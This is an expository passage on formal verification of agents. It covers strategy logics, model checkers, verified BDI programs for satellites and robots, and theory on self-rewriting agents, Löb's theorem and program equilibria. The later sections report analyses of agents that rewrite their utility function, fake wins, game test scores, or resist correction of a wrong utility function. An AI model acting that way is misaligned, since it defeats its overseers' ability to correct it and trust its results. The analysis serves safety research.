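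Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape of cells. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a machine ever halts. For any given machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct a game with finitely many states and three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a team that has to avoid an error state. Agent 3 sees everything and decides how the run branches. The game imitates the machine like this:

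1. Different possible runs stand for different parts of the tape. At any moment, the state of one run records the symbol in one cell, and all the possible runs together spell out the whole tape.
2. Neighbouring runs look the same to one of the two team members. An agent has to act in the same way on runs that it cannot tell apart, so its move in one run also affects the next.
3. The team uses these links to pass the machine's reading head from one cell to its neighbour.
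4. Any move that departs from the machine's program leads to the error state.

The team can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts. A checker that could always decide ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ G ok could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The construction requires memory because the tape can grow without limit, while the game has only finitely many states.

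Alur and colleagues show that if every coalition in the formula has just one member, checking is decidable and takes exponential time. A can therefore find out what it can force by itself, even where no general method exists for A and B as a team. But Huang and Luo (2013), in *A logic of Probabilistic Knowledge and Strategy*, report that when the model includes chance, the problem is undecidable even for a single player with perfect recall, as it is for the full logic of trust.

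Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* that checking what a team can guarantee is decidable when its members can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next one down. A hospital could arrange this by letting a dispatcher see everything A sees, and A everything B sees. The result would not apply to two robots that each hide something from the other.

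The other option is to restrict the coalition's memory. A memoryless strategy picks each move using only what the agent sees now. An agent with 10 possible observations and 3 moves has only 3^10 = 59,049 such strategies, so a computer could try them all. *I Would If I Could* describes the usual algorithm, which guesses a strategy for the coalition, deletes the transitions that this strategy never uses, and checks what is left as an ordinary CTL model. The check covers every remaining path, so a strategy that passes is guaranteed to work however much the agents outside the coalition remember. If no memoryless strategy passes, the coalition might still succeed with some memory.

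On the bridge, A may need one bit of memory to guarantee a safe crossing. Suppose A can see B only during the step when B drives off the bridge in front of A, and A cannot enter during that step. Afterwards the road looks just as it did at the start. If A remembers that B has passed, it can enter safely. Without memory, A has to do the same thing every time it sees an empty road, so it either risks a collision or never crosses.

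A memoryless agent also cannot learn about the others. In Huang and Luo's logic, the engineer fixes in advance how likely each hidden state is given each observation, and these probabilities never change. If the state doesn't record past rounds, a memoryless Bob would judge Alice the same after ten investments as after one. The logic's strategy operator considers only memoryless opponents, so its guarantee may fail against an agent that counts rounds and turns hostile after ten.

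A real robot has some memory, but only a finite amount. For ATL* with full information, a coalition with finite memory can force everything that one with unlimited memory (perfect recall) can. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) shows that this is no longer true once formulas can also set a minimum for a long-run average.

Suppose A earns 1 for each step it spends on deliveries and 0 for each step it spends inspecting the bridge. It must keep returning to inspect the bridge forever, but its long-run average must be 1. If it inspects once every 100 steps, its average is 0.99. With unlimited memory, it can double the gap after each inspection, and the average tends to 1. No finite memory achieves this, because the gaps eventually become too long for any finite counter to track. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* shows that finite memory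 can still approximate the result when a single average is combined with a temporal goal, and it gives tight bounds on how much memory a strategy needs. Real robots have finite memory, so a strategy that averages 0.99 is probably more useful to anyone relying on A than one that needs unlimited memory to average 1.

### Tools

MCMAS checks ATL and CTL formulas, as well as formulas about what agents know. An engineer could use it to confirm that A can always avoid a collision. The input is a program in ISPL, which describes each agent as a separate module. Like NuSMV, MCMAS represents sets of states compactly. It can produce a counterexample to a false formula or a run that illustrates a true one. The latest public release is version 1.3.0, from SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London. SAIL's *Software* page lists MCMAS among the packages the group actively maintains.

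Gutierrez and colleagues built EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, for rational verification. The engineer describes the agents in the SRML language and writes their goals and the specification as linear-time formulas. *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018) lists what EVE can check: whether a game has an equilibrium, whether a formula holds in some equilibrium, and whether it holds in all of them. EVE can also construct the agents' strategies.

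EVE translates the problem into two-player games whose size can be doubly exponential in the size of the input. It requires every agent to see the whole state. Without this requirement, the problem would be undecidable for more than two players. To cover changes of goal, the engineer has to run EVE separately for each combination of goals, which means nine runs for two robots with three possible goals each.

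PRISM-games extends the probabilistic model checker PRISM to games. The engineer writes a PRISM model and specifies which player controls which moves. Version 3.0, released in 2020, added support for simultaneous moves and equilibria. PRISM-games computes the highest probability of success that a coalition can guarantee, so it suits the strategy in which A picks its step at random. For a deadline of 100 steps, the highest guaranteed probability of success is 0.99.

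## Checking the code of an agent program

MCMAS, EVE and PRISM-games check a model that an engineer has written, but the robot runs a program. If the engineer misread the program, or someone later changes it, the result may not hold for the robot. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the executions of the program itself. For agents, it works best when the code keeps beliefs, goals and plans as separate items, because a checker can then look up which goals the agent has at any moment.

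### Where the code adopts and drops goals

Agent programming languages, including AgentSpeak, GOAL and Gwendolen, go back to Yoav Shoham's proposal that programmers should describe agents in terms such as beliefs and commitments. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses Gwendolen to program satellites, rescue robots and a car's cruise control.

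A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually a new belief or a goal, the guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and the body lists the steps to take. If robot B ran such a program, it would repeat this cycle:

1. B reads its sensors and messages, and updates its beliefs.
2. It looks for plans whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true.
3. It selects one of them, which becomes an intention.
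4. It takes the next step of an intention. This may be an action, a change of belief, or the adoption or dropping of a goal.
5. If the step is to wait for something, B suspends the intention until it believes that the thing has happened.

In pseudocode, B's program might look like this:

```
1  new belief ordered                            -> adopt goal delivered
2  goal delivered, if not at-ward                -> drive towards the ward
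3  goal delivered, if at-ward                    -> hand over the dose; add belief delivered
4  new belief battery-low, if goal delivered     -> drop goal delivered; adopt goal battery-full
5  goal battery-full                             -> drive to the charger; wait for battery-full
6  new belief battery-full, if ordered
   and not delivered                             -> adopt goal delivered
```

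B adopts the delivery as a goal in line 1 and can lose it in line 3 or line 4. Line 3 adds the belief "delivered", which ends the goal because a Gwendolen goal of this kind lasts only until the agent has the belief of the same name. Line 4 drops the goal before the delivery is finished. B may still believe the delivery is possible at that point, so anyone who can read the code can see that B is not single-minded. The wait in line 5 suspends an intention but leaves the goal in place, and line 6 takes up the delivery again.

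The cruise control by Dennis and colleagues works similarly. The car has the goal of driving at the speed limit, loses that goal when it reaches the limit, and adopts it again if the car slows down. In a version for several lanes, the car can also drop the goal of overtaking before achieving it.

### Running the program on every input

Agent Java Pathfinder, or AJPF, checks programs in Gwendolen and other agent languages that have a suitable interpreter in Java. It extends Java Pathfinder, a virtual machine that can save a point in a program's execution, return to it later and continue in a different way. AJPF's formulas combine the linear-time operators with five kinds of statement:

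| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| believes(B, x) | x follows from B's beliefs |
| has-goal(B, x) | x is among B's goals |
| intends(B, x) | x is among B's goals and B has selected a plan for it |
| does(B, x) | the last action to change the environment was B's action x |
| percept(x) | x is true in the simulated environment |

Here x must be a simple fact or action, so a formula cannot nest one mental state inside another, as in "A believes that B intends to deliver". The language also has no probabilities.

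Suppose an engineer wants to check G (believes(B, ordered) → F believes(B, delivered)), which means that whenever B believes it has an order, it eventually believes it has delivered.

1. AJPF starts the interpreter with B's program. It also turns the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks what the run still has to fulfil.
2. When B reads its sensors, a stand-in for the outside world decides at random which percepts B receives. AJPF treats every random decision as a fork and saves it. B's program has four percepts (ordered, at-ward, battery-low and battery-full), so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations each time.
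3. The interpreter takes B through its cycle as it would in the hospital. AJPF reads B's beliefs, goals and actions from the interpreter's own data and updates the automaton.
4. When the program and the automaton reach a combination that AJPF has already explored, AJPF returns to a saved fork and takes another branch.
5. If AJPF finds a run that breaks the formula, it returns that run. If it runs out of branches first, the formula is true.

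B's program fails this test. In one run B never perceives that it has reached the ward, and in another its battery runs low on every attempt. The engineer can exclude such runs by adding assumptions to the formula: if driving towards the ward always leads B to believe it is there, and the battery never runs low, then B eventually believes it has delivered. Dennis and colleagues prefer this to building the assumptions into a model of the environment, because people who rely on the agent can read the assumptions in the formula.

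Some of the combinations make no physical sense, such as a battery that is low and full at once. In the cruise-control example, AJPF checked cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Such combinations can cause false alarms, although Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could send contradictory signals.

### Satellites that repair themselves

Satellites in low orbit are in contact with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so they have to make many decisions alone. In Dennis and colleagues' main case study, each satellite obtains a plan for reaching its place in a formation, follows it and then holds its position. It has three thrusters, called x, y and z, with two fuel lines each, and it can switch lines if one breaks. A leader assigns the positions. These are some of the results, from a laptop:

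| Property | Failures considered | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | none | 33 | 10 s |
| The same | x thruster, always repairable | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes either that it is holding the position or that a thruster is broken | all three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader eventually believes that the four satellites are in a line | none | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
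| Whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The first three results assume that planning succeeds, and the first two also assume that following a plan leads the satellite to believe it has arrived. The last two assume that every satellite the leader instructs eventually reports that it is in position. When the researchers tried to extend the second property to failures of all three thrusters, with the same repair assumptions for each, the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

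The team had tested the software in simulation and on a physical test rig, but model checking still found errors. For example, the program had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke again after a repair, or for a report of a broken thruster that arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for these cases.

The study also shows how easily a formula can fail to express what was intended. Dennis and colleagues report that the leader never believes it has assigned one satellite to two positions at once. But their formula only rules out the leader believing it has assigned a satellite to the left, middle and right together. It would still hold if the leader believed it had assigned a satellite to just the left and the middle.

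### What the proof covers

For the cruise control, Dennis and colleagues proved

G (does(car, accelerate) → believes(car, safe))

The car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. This holds for every sequence of percepts in the check and every change of goal the program can make in response. The formula does not mention goals, but AJPF runs the code that changes them, so the engineer doesn't have to list the legal changes or estimate their probabilities, both of which the trust game requires.

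Dennis and colleagues describe the general aim as showing that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The cruise-control formula is stronger because it also forbids a car to accelerate when it has formed no belief about the distance. Someone who relies on an agent should ask for this stronger version, because the weaker one allows an unsafe action whenever the agent has not formed the belief that it is unsafe.

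Like Rao and Georgeff's theorems, both versions concern only what the agent believes. If the sensor misses a lorry, the car may accelerate and crash without violating the formula. A conclusion about what happens on the road also requires that the belief is accurate and that the distance it stands for prevents collisions. Loos and colleagues had proved the point about distance with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, but the accuracy of the belief remains an assumption about the sensors.

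Dennis and colleagues combined such assumptions with a result from AJPF in a search-and-rescue example, where a robot looks for a buried person on a grid of nine squares. AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, that it is right about its own position, and that the person stays still. From these statements, a separate theorem prover derived that the robot finds the person. If the person can crawl from square to square, the proof fails, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

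The guarantee also covers only the inputs included in the check. For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues collected the possible messages by reading the programs of the other agents in the team, so the results do not cover agents outside the team, corrupted messages or agents that lie. They also treated reasoning as instantaneous, so percepts could change only when an agent acted. In the hospital example, if the engineer left cancelled orders out of the percepts, AJPF never runs the lines of B's program that drop the goal when the order is cancelled.

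### Translating the program for faster checkers

AJPF is slow because it executes real Java code and explores the program again for every formula. In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) instead translate programs written in vGOAL, their extension of GOAL, into models for existing checkers. Each state of a model records every agent's beliefs and current goal. They prove that the model behaves the same as the program under vGOAL's formal semantics. NuSMV can then check branching-time formulas, and Storm can check formulas with probabilities.

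They tested this on a warehouse system in which three robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off point. Each robot works through a list of deliveries, and a further agent controls access to locations so that the robots don't collide. Three of their ten scenarios were:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to generate the model | Time to check two properties in NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
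| 1 | 1,799 | 90 s | 1.7 s |
| 2 | 16,139 | 55 min | 95 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min |

The total for two deliveries per robot is 57 minutes, compared with 79 minutes for a satellite check of about the same size in AJPF. This comparison is rough because the programs and computers were different, but it suggests that translation does not make a single check much faster. Translation saves time when the engineer checks further formulas, because they can reuse the model and spend a minute or two on each formula instead of another hour. Yang and Holvoet also cite an earlier comparison in which one property took 9 hours in AJPF and 65 seconds in SPIN, another checker that works on translated models.

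Yang and Holvoet offer a shortcut for long lists of deliveries. It checks each robot alone, then all three together for every combination of one delivery per robot. In the largest scenario, this took 25 minutes instead of more than seven hours. If the shortcut finds an error, the program is faulty, but Yang and Holvoet do not prove that it catches every faulty program. A clean result is therefore useful for debugging but gives no guarantee to someone who relies on the robots.

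The properties are also weaker than a customer might hope. One is that the robots are always safe, but the other is only that some error-free run achieves all the goals. In the probabilistic version, the translation treats the robots' choices as random. If a robot can choose between two actions that never fail, the translation gives each a probability of 1/2, although nothing in the program supports that figure.

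### Verified agents in nuclear robots

Some recent work verifies only a small part of a robot's software. *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) does this for a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate, verified Gwendolen agent can stop it. The agent has one plan, which stops the robot and adds the belief "stopped" when the agent gains the belief "too close".

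The researchers used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. But the plan adds this second belief immediately after the stop command, so the formula would be true even if the command never reached the wheels. Benjumea and colleagues covered part of that gap with a second proof in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. They proved that the component between the navigation software and the wheels replaces every speed command with zero after receiving a stop request. In laboratory tests with cones and barrels, the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

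Two details weaken the AJPF result. The robot was originally required to stop immediately when an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, but AJPF cannot express explicit timing, so "immediately" became "eventually". In the code that Benjumea and colleagues print, the stand-in for the outside world generates only the percept "stopped", never "too close". If the full code does the same, the formula is trivially true, because the agent never believes it is too close. Benjumea and colleagues also note that stopping may not be safe if the robot comes to rest near a hazard.

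Explicit goals and plans can also help people question an agent before they rely on it. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose that an inspector could ask a rover why it can't go to a certain place. The rover would evaluate the instruction to go there without carrying it out, and report which condition blocks the plan. The hospital could similarly ask B what would make it abandon a delivery.

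Newer designs are still compared with agent languages. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares its approach with 2APL, a language with explicit beliefs, goals and rules for repairing plans. In the paper's design, contracts limit what an agent may do, even when a language model makes the decisions.

### When the plans change after verification

AJPF's result applies to the program it ran. A robot that works for years may need new plans as its hardware wears out, and Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, outline how an agent could adopt them safely. Their example is a Mars rover that drives between waypoints:

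1. The rover keeps a description of each action, with the conditions it needs and the results it should have.
2. It compares the actual results with the expected ones. An action that keeps failing goes from "functional" to "suspect" and finally to "deprecated".
3. A planner looks for existing actions that could replace the deprecated one, such as a different route. If there are none, the rover learns a new action.
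4. The planner patches the plan, and AJPF verifies the program again.

This is still a research proposal. Stringer and colleagues assume that a changed plan must be verified again. They suggest that the whole system may not need to be verified again if the new action achieves some or all of the old action's results, but they leave the exact conditions open.

Suppose B's gripper wears out and B learns to put the dose down outside the ward door instead of handing it over. If the new routine has the same name in the program, line 3 still adds the belief "delivered". That belief is now false, but AJPF's result still holds, because neither the program nor its percepts have changed and AJPF had already tried every combination of percepts after that action. The engineer therefore has to check again that the action has the effect the program relies on. If the replacement changes the plans themselves,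 AJPF must also check the new program.

When one of several agents changes, an engineer can sometimes keep part of the proof. Dennis and colleagues checked a searching robot and a rubble-lifting robot separately, then combined the results by assuming that messages between them always arrive. If the searcher gets new plans, the engineer has to check it again, but the lifter's result still holds as long as the searcher sends only messages that the lifter's check allowed for.

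Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, identifies changes that need no new check. Her agents' plans are finite automata, which are simpler than Gwendolen programs. She considers properties saying that something never happens and properties saying that one event is always eventually followed by another. In her example, two rovers collect samples for a lander, and the lander must never transmit to Earth while a rover is delivering to it. If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can delete the action of transmitting. Both kinds of property still hold after this change, because deleting an action only removes runs, and a linear-time formula that was true of every run is true of those that remain.

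This reasoning needs care with agent programs because removing a plan can create new runs. B may then stand still, as in BDI-ATLES. If the interpreter tries plans in a fixed order, it may also run a later plan that never ran before.

Gordon developed methods for changes that might break a property, which recheck only the affected part of the plan. One was up to half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan again. Speed matters for an agent that changes its plans while working, since the largest satellite check above took well over an hour. B could keep using its verified plans until a new check finishes, but if those plans no longer work, it may have to stop. Stringer and colleagues recommend a controlled stop wherever learning from failure would be dangerous, as with drones.

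## Agents that can rewrite their own code

The rover that Stringer and colleagues describe can adopt new plans, but its rule for adopting them stays fixed. An agent that can edit all of its own code can edit that rule too. If robot B could replace its program, a new version might drop deliveries for reasons the old one didn't allow, and the version after that might accept any rewrite. The hospital would therefore want a gate, a procedure that reads each proposed program and accepts or rejects it before B installs it.

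### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every possible behaviour has that property or none does. The theorem concerns only what a program does, so a computer can still easily check facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

Rice's proof, like Dima and Ţiplea's proof about teams, relies on the fact that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. Suppose an algorithm could tell, for every robot program, whether the robot ever takes a dose into the charging bay. To find out whether some program M halts, an engineer could write a robot program that runs M while the robot stands still, and then has the robot take a dose into the bay. The robot would take a dose into the bay if and only if M halts, so the algorithm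 could be used to tell whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same construction to any test of whether an AI system's outputs suit its inputs.

Rice's theorem concerns a single method that must work for all programs. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions, it does not rule out a decision in a particular case. AJPF can settle questions about B's six-line program because that program has only finitely many combinations of beliefs and goals to explore. The hospital could also use a gate that accepts a program only if it finds a proof of safety within an hour. If its proofs are sound, this gate never accepts an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones. Rice's theorem excludes only a gate that always answers, accepts every safe program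 and rejects every unsafe one.

### Recent claims that alignment is undecidable

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study gates that should accept exactly those rewrites that improve an agent. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Suppose the current program p scores 0. Someone who has the gate's code can write a candidate q that works like this:

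1. q runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects q, because q is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Adding randomness to the gate does not help. If a gate that tossed coins gave the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every candidate, a computer could go through all the possible coin tosses and pick the more likely answer, which would make a gate that never errs.

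Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher that only has to pick an improvement from any list of proposals that contains one. This fails too, because a proposal can make its behaviour depend on which proposal the searcher picks. They acknowledge that their result for gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they add an explicit candidate that exploits its evaluator, and the result for searchers. The hospital can still be cautious despite both results, since a gate that rejects q only misses an improvement.

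The guarantees hold again if the gate runs a limited number of proposals, each for a limited time, and compares their scores, but they then cover only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises this score and lowers the true one. For example, each new version of B might deliver one more dose during a test shift by braking later, which halves the life of its brakes. Every version would pass the test but deliver fewer doses over its life than the one before.

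In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the more sweeping claim that nobody can verify that a generally intelligent system is safe, or that it will remain safe as it modifies itself. Gumbau Mezquita grants that a computer can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but argues that a general system may turn into any of infinitely many others, and that no algorithm can decide every safety question about all finite systems. The argument therefore depends mainly on the system's ability to rewrite itself.

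Gumbau Mezquita models rewriting as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. For certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether rewriting preserves its safety status. This result is correct and, as the preprint points out, is Rice's theorem applied to the property "stays as safe as it was". But it does not imply Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

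A small counterexample uses a property from the preprint, that a program gives an answer to every input. Suppose the rewriting rule produces a successor that runs the old program on both 0 and the actual input. If the two answers agree, the successor returns that answer plus one. If they differ, it runs forever. Starting from a program that always returns 0, the rule produces one that always returns 1, then one that always returns 2, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a two-line induction proves that every version answers every input. The rule also meets the conditions of the theorem, because other programs lose the property when they are rewritten. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged has a successor that runs forever on every input except 0. The theorem therefore rules out a general test for this rule, even though the property can be proved for this particular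 agent.

Because of Rice's theorem, Melo and colleagues propose building systems from parts and operations with proven properties instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. In one of their designs, a judge function checks each output of a model, and a filter replaces any failing output with a harmless one that passes. The filtered system satisfies the judge by construction, whatever the model does. The judge must still be correct, and if the model runs in a loop, as an agent does, approving each output is little evidence that their combined effect is acceptable.

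Melo and colleagues therefore want agents to reach a final state within a limited number of steps. This makes properties decidable if the inputs are also limited in length, since a computer could in principle try every input. Halting alone is not enough. A program could take a number n, run another program M for n steps and misbehave if M has finished by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves means deciding whether M halts.

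### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

If B runs the gate itself and demands a proof of safety, it meets a different obstacle, which comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Write □φ for "S has a proof of φ". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, state the theorem as follows:

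if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ expresses trust in S, because it means that if S has a proof of φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this formula only when it can already prove φ. For example, if S proved the formula for the statement 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied what this means for agents that build their own successors. They call agents "tiling" if they approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. In the hospital, the difficulty arises like this:

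1. B takes an action only if it has a proof in S that the action is safe.
2. B considers installing a successor, B2, which follows the same rule and also uses S.
3. B cannot foresee everything B2 will do, so it tries to prove that any action B2 takes will be safe.
4. B knows that B2 takes an action only if S proves the action safe. To conclude that the action really is safe, B needs S to prove "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe".
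5. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only for actions that it already proves safe. B needs it for every action B2 might take, including those it has not examined and those that are in fact dangerous.

So if S is sound, B cannot approve B2 by this argument, even though B2 reasons exactly as B does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, explains why delegation is harder than approving one action. If B2 showed B each proof before acting, B could check it line by line. But to let B2 act alone, B must trust in advance every proof B2 might find.

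One way around this is to give B2 a weaker system than B's. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 be PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+1 proves that any safety property provable in PA is true. If such a property were false, some finite run would violate it, and PA could verify that run. PA would then prove both the property and its negation, which contradicts the axiom that PA is consistent. So B can start with PA+3 and approve a successor that uses PA+2. But after three rewrites only PA is left, and the next version must use a still weaker system. Consistency isn't enough for liveness properties, because no finite run could refute a false claim that a dose eventually arrives.

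The reply reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and no agent's reasoning falls below a chosen strength. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a proof that certain agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. Soares shows that they can prove these facts in one kind of causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which. This approach requires B to have a suitable model of the hospital and be able to prove things about it.

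Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions about knowledge and belief: an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes that it has those beliefs, and it believes everything the logic can prove. Combined with sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions yield Löb's theorem, which makes several standard logics of knowledge and belief inconsistent. The paper presents two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to weaken one of the assumptions or restrict self-referential sentences, so B's reasoning would lose a principle that engineers usually take for granted.

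B could also rely on probabilities instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. B would then accept B2 because B2 is likely to do well, though it might not.

That may be a smaller loss than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent's proofs about its environment depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is fair for a claim such as "the dose will reach the ward", but it does not apply to a claim about B2's code alone, such as "this program never sends the command to open the tray while B2 is moving", which is purely mathematical.

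### When an agent keeps its utility function

Even if B could prove which rewrites are safe, it might not want to make only those, depending on how it evaluates its own future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action has two parts, something it does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function assigns a number to each history, and the agent wants to maximize the sum of these numbers, with later ones counting for less.

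They illustrate the risk with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses this command depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
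- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A realistic agent also judges by its current utility function, but correctly predicts how a rewrite would change its actions.

Suppose B has the same choice. Its deliveries earn 0.8 per step on average, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so continuing to deliver is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. If B makes the rewrite, it will value every outcome equally and stand idle from the next step on.

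| Kind of agent | Value of carrying on | Value of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | makes the rewrite |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | may do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | keeps its utility function |

The hedonistic B counts 1 for every step after the rewrite, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant B expects to keep delivering no matter how it changes itself, so it might damage its own circuits by accident. The realistic B sees that the rewrite would leave only the current step's delivery.

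Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. A suboptimal successor would do worse after at least one possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, installing that successor would lower its expected utility, so an optimal agent would never do it. The same reasoning applies to each later rewrite. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

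The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches. It assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, although by Rice's theorem no algorithm can work this out for every program. It also assumes that nothing interferes with the agent's internals. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened. This would change what the agent observes but not its utility function.

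A stable utility function gives someone relying on B only a limited guarantee, because B's goals and intentions can still change whenever a change serves that function. A realistic B may well abandon a delivery to recharge, for example. Stability is also unwelcome if the hospital gave B the wrong utility function, because a realistic B will resist the hospital's attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may stop exploring or turn off its ability to learn better values if doing so raises its expected utility.

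### Programs that read each other's code

An agent that can read another agent's code has less need to guess what the other wants. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs might be:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice 0, Bob 3 |
| Alice defects | Alice 3, Bob 0 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

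In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit programs, and each program reads the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one.

One such pair consists of two copies of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both players then get 2. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 1. But adding a comment to one program is enough to make both defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulates the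 other simulating it, without end.

Barasz and colleagues solve this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues use a result first proved by Vladimir Slepnev to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Let P be "Alice's FairBot cooperates" and Q be "Bob's FairBot cooperates", and let □ now stand for provability in PA.

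1. From the code of Bob's program, PA proves □P → Q. From Alice's, it proves □Q → P.
2. If PA proves P and Q together, it proves each of them, so PA proves □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q).
3. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P ∧ Q.
4. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem helps here because the programs guarantee the formula in step 2, since a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. B had no such guarantee for B2, because finding a proof that an action is safe does not make it safe. The same argument would show that both programs defect if each were written to defect on finding a proof that the other defects, and to cooperate otherwise.

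The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use different formal systems, if these have enough in common. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same proof in an appendix as an example of a program equilibrium. The equilibrium holds because no program gets more than 2 against FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof in PA+1 that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA is too weak to prove this about FairBot. FairBot defects against such a program because PA has no proof that the program cooperates, and showing that PA lacks a proof of something false requires assuming that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.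 But no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can single out any one program and defect only against it.

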